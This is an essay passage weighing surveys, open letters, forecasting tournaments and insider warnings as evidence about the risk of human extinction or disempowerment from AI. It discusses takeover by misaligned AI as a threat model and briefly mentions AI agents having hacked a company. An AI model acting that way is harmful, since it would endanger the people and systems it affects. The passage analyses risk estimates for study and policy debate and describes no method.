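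Response rates also differed between the groups, at 65% among the Oxford participants and 10% among the Greek researchers. As a result, people from the Oxford meetings supplied 72 of the 170 responses and pulled the combined figure up to 18%. Müller and Bostrom reported the four groups separately, but quoting only the total as the opinion of "experts" hides a fourfold difference between them.

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields at a summit estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered causes other than AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent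 disempowerment was the greater danger. The organisers had invited people partly because they took such risks seriously, so a high median was to be expected.

The highest figures came from a lecture audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before anyone spoke and again afterwards. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They borrowed the question from AI Impacts but told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the answers. The title of the talk presumably raised them too, since people who find the book's claim absurd are less likely to attend.

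| Who answered | What they estimated | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greek AI researchers, 2013 | Existential catastrophe, if machines can do most jobs | Mean 6% |
| Participants in two Oxford AI conferences, 2012 | The same | Mean 24% |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Leaders at an existential-risk summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
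| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, with companies unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

In the Harvard results, people who had read a lot about the danger gave much the same probabilities on average before the talk as people who hadn't. Afterwards, 60% of those with only a little exposure to the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, but the contrast suggests that a single talk can change a newcomer's estimate substantially.

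Safety researchers sometimes say that other AI researchers disagree with them because those researchers don't know the arguments. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with a background in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. (P(doom) is, informally, someone's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew terms from AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence". The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these terms.

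According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results contradict this, since 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had at most heard of the idea, which is one of the main arguments for the danger, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

Field suggests that this lack of familiarity influences how people judge the risk. It may, but the reverse is also possible, because a researcher who thinks the danger is far-fetched has no reason to read about it. One of the survey's terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for what a friendly AI should aim at, is a poor test of whether someone can judge extinction risk, since a person could understand every current safety experiment without having heard of it. The safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample and came mostly from one Cambridge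 fellowship, knew less than the others about the harder machine learning concepts, so each group could accuse the other of ignorance.

Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Either figure alone is accurate but gives an incomplete picture of their views.

### A thousand opinions or ten

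Averaging many people's estimates cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. AI researchers take similar courses, read the same papers and watch the same products succeed, so the whole field probably shares some errors.

Suppose that *n* people each estimate a quantity, that they are equally reliable, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. If *r* is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 they all make the same mistake. Let V be the variance of one person's error, which measures how far off that person tends to be. The variance of the error in their average is then V × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. An average of *m* fully independent estimates would have a variance of V ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

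*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten independent opinions. The first hundred people count as about nine, and the other nine hundred add less than one. At this correlation, the total stays below ten however many people a survey includes. If the correlation were 0.01, 1,000 people would count as about 91.

Nobody knows how strongly respondents' errors about extinction risk are correlated, because measuring those errors requires knowing the right answer. The calculation still shows why a very large sample can mislead. AI Impacts could measure its respondents' opinions quite precisely with 2,778 answers, but that many answers may be hardly better than a hundred as evidence about whether the opinions are right.

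### What a signature commits someone to

Survey respondents at least answer in private. People who sign an open statement usually know who has already signed, and a name like Hinton's may encourage others to add theirs, so signatures are likely to be more correlated than survey answers. A list of signatories also doesn't show how many people read the statement and decided not to sign.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Musk and eventually tens of thousands of others signed it. The signatories endorsed a policy. Some feared extinction, but the letter also raised misinformation and lost jobs, and a person could want a pause for those reasons alone. Signing also did not oblige anyone to stop work, and Musk announced his own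 AI company, xAI, that July.

A one-sentence statement published two months after the letter says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the text was short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed.

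The one-sentence statement of 2023 could attract so many signatories only because it left out most of what they disagreed about. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and asks for no particular law. Someone could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 99%. A signature therefore shows that a person considers the danger real enough to deserve attention, but not that they think extinction is likely. The signatures still mattered at the time, because names like Hinton's made it hard to attribute such worries to futurists and science-fiction authors, as the 2009 panel had done.

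Pollsters have since used the same sentence as a survey question, which measures the share of people who agree with it. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the audience at their own talk, polled before it began. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to an American poll in September 2026 saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. These figures matter to politicians, but the public has no special knowledge of the subject, and many people may agree because they have heard the experts' warnings.

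In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry also signed. Their support shows that the proposal appealed to very different people, but it is not evidence of what a superintelligence would do. The introduction listed economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction, so signing didn't commit anyone to a view about which danger was most likely.

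One condition for lifting the ban is "broad scientific consensus", which requires someone to decide which scientists to count. People who publish on machine learning might reach a consensus years before safety researchers do, and the surveys suggest that people who attend summits on existential risk might never reach one.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It warns of AI that people can't understand or control but doesn't mention extinction. The signatories' comments differed widely. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted it to be common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Laura Weidinger compared AI with electricity and wanted assurance that it would serve the public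 interest. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, comparing the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A signature would be stronger evidence of conviction if the signer risked something by giving it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge to leave work on AI capabilities for some months, which would take effect only if enough researchers at all the frontier labs made the same promise. The idea was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A researcher who signed such a pledge would be risking income and a career.

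### Numbers as a guide to policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observations of the sky. There are no past cases of extinction from AI and no accepted theory of it, they argued, so estimates rest on personal judgement whose accuracy nobody can measure.

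Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine and dispute, and that a number an expert can't explain isn't such a reason. They still recommended policies that would make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

One experiment seems to justify their doubts about the numbers. According to AI Impacts, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A regulator who multiplied the probability by the harm would reach very different conclusions from the two sets of answers.

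Grace finds this result surprising and says that, as far as she knows, it has appeared only once. She doubts that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny, since someone who wanted a very small whole number would choose 0 or 1. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher answers, though more thought should have lowered the numbers if they were just a careless way of saying "almost never". These are good reasons to think that researchers believe the 5% figure, but they don't show that researchers have any way of telling 5% from 0.5%.

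Grace largely agrees with the critics about the forecasts' reliability. She writes that there is little reason to think it is high and that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. But she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, which would have been reassuring if true, and the surveys showed that it was false. Second, policymakers have to guess how dangerous a technology is, because even a decision to let it go ahead depends on such a guess. She would prefer the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide.

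Her first reason depends only on many researchers taking the possibility seriously, so it holds even if every individual estimate is uninformative. Her second reason depends on researchers guessing better than officials do, which is likely for the capability step but much less likely for lethality or the human response.

How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. A rule that companies must report serious accidents is cheap and useful whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 10%, so a legislator could vote for it without choosing between Grace and her critics. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up whatever benefits the technology might bring, perhaps for decades. The ban is easy to justify if the risk is 10% and much harder if it is one in a million, so a legislator voting either way is relying on a guess about the risk.

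## Forecasting records

A record of past forecasts could show whether AI researchers guess better than officials, as Grace expects they do. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock began asking people for probabilities and later checking them against what happened.

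A forecasting record seems like the fairest reason to believe someone because it doesn't depend on anything else about them. If someone gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, roughly eighty should happen, whatever the forecaster's credentials. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament that tracked accuracy in this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that the tournament showed some people do much better than others. The best became known as superforecasters.

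Superforecasters earned that name on questions that mostly closed within two years, so their skill may not extend to forecasts about 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposed a new kind of forecasting tournament, acknowledged that long-term debates stall "because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". It suggested scoring people strictly on near-term questions while experimenting with ways to judge their answers to distant ones.

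### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts so that the two sides could argue before forecasting again.

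The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they offered money for accuracy on questions that would close in 2024 and 2030, for persuasive arguments, and for accurately predicting other participants' answers.

The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

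Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. Participants had little fear that the results would embarrass them on questions about the distant future. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that they were looking for such support. The pattern could also reflect sincere belief, because someone who expects danger only from superhuman AI has no reason to make odd forecasts about next year. But sincere belief doesn't explain why the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

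The experts may not have been the best people to make the case. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried than most, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought the discussion covered too many questions, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. As with surveys, the experts' median partly reflects who chose to take part.

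The institute later ran a smaller study that gave 22 people who disagreed about AI longer to work out why. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. But when the question covered the next thousand years, and counted a major fall in population or in people's well-being as well as extinction, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go very badly, but after 2100 or in ways short of existential catastrophe.

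Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before the tournament. His usual excuses for not deferring to experts are that they have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but neither applied here. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, and observed that the superforecasters and experts hadn't deferred to each other either.

### Scoring the near-term questions

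In September 2025 the institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of which had closed by the middle of that year. Four concerned what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
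| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. By Bayes' rule, the ratios measure how far each result should move a listener towards the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the listener could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1. A listener who began at even odds between the two groups would then be more than 98% confident that the experts had the better view.

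The results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four. A superforecaster who had foreseen the MATH score would surely have raised the other three forecasts too. If the four results amounted to a single surprise, the listener should count it once, at roughly 3 to 1, which would raise a probability of 50% only to 75%. The right figure is probably closer to 75% than to 98%.

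Other contests had similar results, though. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating it.

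Over all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. They had also expected faster progress in climate technology, and their forecasts there were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have foreseen AI's progress because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in technology and AI did advance rapidly.

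Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But neither the typical participant nor the participants' combined forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule can't be used to forecast extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were. Sceptics therefore can't cite the superforecasters' general skill as proof that 0.38% is right, and the same goes for advocates who cite the experts' better AI forecasts in support of 3%. Forecasters with strong records also disagree outside the tournament. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at about 25%.

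More questions close in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. As Astral Codex Ten points out, humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right on extinction. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity did survive, someone who had considered the two groups equally likely to be right should raise the superforecasters' probability only to 50.7%.

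### The panel of 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has asked more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the project, known as LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Their co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy.

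In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. It was 2% if progress is slow, meaning that AI is only a capable assistant.

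None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk. The panel kept the tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe, so an event that counts as one could leave more than seven billion people alive. The definition also leaves out a takeover that kills few people but permanently deprives humanity of power, which many advocates would count as an existential catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction from AI was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. Applying that fraction to the 2026 panel's figures would be a guess, because different people answered.

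The two studies' catastrophe figures are easier to compare. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, even though AI had advanced much faster than the 2022 experts expected. The most likely explanation is the change of experts. The newer panel includes many economists, computer scientists and policy researchers, whom the institute selected for their knowledge of AI in general rather than of existential risk.

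The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, over the nine months to spring 2026, the superforecasters on the panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Even so, AI nearly met one of their forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. They expected AI to reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half hours, and a model from Anthropic reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May.

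The Forecasting Research Institute now also asks AI models for forecasts, because the best of them have roughly matched superforecasters on ordinary questions. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 across four models was 12.3%, more than twice the human experts' figure. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models, like the superforecasters, have track records only on questions that close soon.

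### *AI 2027* and the survey of 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo had a forecasting record before he published *AI 2027*. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, he correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that these technical forecasts held up, but most of his forecasts about politics and culture didn't.

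*AI 2027* describes companies using AI to automate AI research, which causes a surge in capabilities and puts humanity in danger. Its most dramatic events fall in 2027 and later, so nobody can score them yet. A delay of a few years wouldn't refute every author, since one of them, Eli Lifland, has given 2031 as his median date for AGI. But the public will probably judge the authors by the year in the title.

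A survey of 421 people was an earlier, partial test of the same outlook. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the results. Most of these forecasters were fairly worried about AI, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

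The forecasters predicted technical progress well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming one. They predicted AI's effects in the world less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

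Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same on short-range questions as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, these scores didn't show which long-range view was right.

### What 2026 did to reputations

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere keep failing on it. His example is a summer forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these problems, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

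That autumn Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. In Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated progress, mostly by a little. The forecasts Todd himself published in March 2025, which critics called hype, also underestimated progress.

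Choosing predictions differently gives nearly the opposite result. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the "loudest" public claims about AI, and only one of the five settled by September came true. The failures include Hinton's claim about radiologists and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Claims often get attention because they are extreme, so a list of the loudest is bound to contain many failures. The list still reflects fairly well what a newspaper reader would have heard.

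Sceptics also have forecasting records. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* tests, among other claims, Zitron's 2024 statement that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains with some justice that Musk moved his forecast of superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027 after it failed. Neither example is much evidence about extinction.

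Some people who worried about AI also failed to foresee how fast it would move. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the safety community's best-known model for predicting when AGI will arrive, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, underestimated how quickly companies would increase the computing power behind AI. Cotra came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey, so a forecaster who makes an early mistake can still do well later.

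In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's results in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher known for expecting slower progress, moved much less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, and a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) recommends looking beyond current abilities and asking how hard each task is, including how hard it is to tell an AI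 whether it has succeeded. Computers can easily check a mathematical proof, but not a business strategy or a medical treatment. On that reasoning, success in mathematics needn't mean that AI will soon succeed at other work.

People who foresaw rapid progress in AI have earned more trust about what it will be able to do next, but how much more depends on whether they had a method. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted the success of neural networks. He adds that Ray Kurzweil, one of the few who did predict it, made other forecasts so precise that they seemed to rule out a sound method. Extending trend lines on a graph is at least a method that other people can copy and check.

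### From capability to extinction

When the tournament's organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about what AGI would do and whether people could stop it, rather than about how capable AI would become.

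A good record of forecasting capability does bear on extinction risk indirectly. If we take the LEAP experts' figures for catastrophe at face value and assume for simplicity that progress will be either rapid or slow, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. If the events of 2026 persuade that person to raise the 20% to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. Forecasters who were right about speed would then have nearly doubled the estimate, but they would still be far from showing that catastrophe is likely.

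Their records are weakest on the human response, the last step in the chain to extinction. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture increasingly determine how AI will go, and that the methods that worked for predicting technical progress either don't apply to these areas or give wrong answers. The 2025 survey's results fit this pattern.

### Crying wolf

At a conference in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

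Advocates reply that their critics rarely cite a prediction of catastrophe whose date has passed. The open letter and the statement of 2023 gave no date for extinction. Hinton said that year that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, its stated worry was misuse such as misinformation. Asking for a law isn't a prediction either, since a law can guard against a disaster that its supporters don't expect.

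This reply is mostly right, with some exceptions. Yudkowsky's early forecast about nanotechnology had a date and failed. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Some proposed rules also set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggested strict controls for a class of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The threshold was a level of computing power that Meta had already exceeded with a model anyone could download. This gave people a reason to take the next threshold less seriously, although it wasn't a failed prediction.

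When an AI model is released and causes no harm, that counts against people who said that model would be dangerous, but counts little against those who said the danger would begin only when AI could outwit people, because they also expected earlier models to be harmless. However, they can keep moving the point at which the danger begins. Some advocates have accepted a limit, saying that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035, critics may fairly accuse them of crying wolf.

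Fast progress in AI may bring a harder test of extinction forecasts sooner. If AI comes to outperform people at nearly everything and humans stay in control of it for years, those who warn of extinction will no longer be able to say that the dangerous systems haven't arrived.

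## Current and former employees of AI companies

People who work at AI companies see new systems before anyone else, so they may know sooner than the public if one is dangerous. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs relied on that advantage in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how great the various risks were. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society.

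The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments could oversee them effectively, but that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories wanted companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

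Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier lab. The others had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had reportedly made a routine practice of putting lifelong non-disparagement clauses in its contracts, under which people who left and then criticised the company would lose all the equity they had already earned. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, wrote to Sam Altman about these reports.

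The "Right to Warn" letter called for employees to be free to raise concerns about AI, but contained few warnings of its own. It mentioned extinction once, after inequality and misinformation, as a possible result of losing control of AI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, though they could not confirm what was in OpenAI's files. Readers learned that the companies were withholding information but were not told what it was.

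One signatory, William Saunders, testified to the US Senate that September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024). He wanted independent oversight and a duty to share test results. A former employee is a good witness to how a company makes decisions, because outsiders mostly see only what it announces.

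### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear.

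Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN, and the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini suggests that this warning spread further than earlier ones because AI agents had recently hacked a company, people were already anxious about data centers and jobs, Coxon sounded sure of himself, and Hubinger quickly agreed with him. Forlini does not list a newly disclosed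 fact about AI as one of the reasons.

Journalists disagreed about how senior the two men were. Forlini called Hubinger Anthropic's head of alignment, Scientific American called him an alignment science lead, and Philip Ball called him an engineer. Some of Coxon's opponents wrongly described him as an entry-level employee, though he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Rank shouldn't have mattered so much, but the posts gave readers little else to judge them by.

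On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports. Hinton's own estimate was already 10% to 20% in the coming decades, so he was mostly saying that Hubinger agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders told the same programme that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this. Sanders pointed to Hinton to show that the warning didn't come only from junior developers, which is a fair reply to people who dismissed Coxon for his age. But Hinton had left Google more than three years earlier, so his support was the opinion of an eminent scientist and added nothing to what Coxon had seen inside the labs.

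Candidates and chief executives took sides within a week. Koopman (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* that members of the British parliament summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on 22 September. Two days later, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson and tech CEOs to meet on AI Sept. 29* that the President would meet the heads of the AI companies as pressure for regulation mounted. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, Gold (2026) expected Washington to celebrate the visitors rather than reprimand them.

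Trump hosted tech executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He announced a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He promised the same day never to stifle AI's growth. According to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), he had also said that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI.

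Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger, helped to shape the accord. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. So three weeks after an employee accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, the government responded by letting the companies police themselves. The Right to Warn signatories had specifically said that they didn't trust companies to do this. It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced the September politics, because the heads of several AI companies had also called for caution.

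### What colleagues believe

In his warning, Coxon told the public what people at the labs believe, what their companies are building, and what may happen to the world as a result. Lab employees are very well placed to report their colleagues' beliefs. They also have real knowledge of unreleased systems, though others often cannot check it. Working at a lab is much less help in predicting whether humanity will survive.

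The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, accepts much of what Coxon said about his colleagues. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that someone who had spent about three years at the two companies could presumably describe thinking that was common there, though not universal. Hubinger's reply corroborated it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, published his own concerns the same week. Nobody outside the companies could have reported that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Coxon's account of this is hearsay, but his former colleagues were well placed to contradict it, and the best-known reply from one of them supported his account.

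"The people building AI" is a vague phrase. The lab employees who signed July's joint statement on automated research, for instance, had very different reasons for doing so. Researchers hear most from their own teams and friends, and frightened people may talk about the danger more than calm ones do. A confidential survey of everyone at the labs would therefore be a better guide than any individual to how many agree with Coxon.

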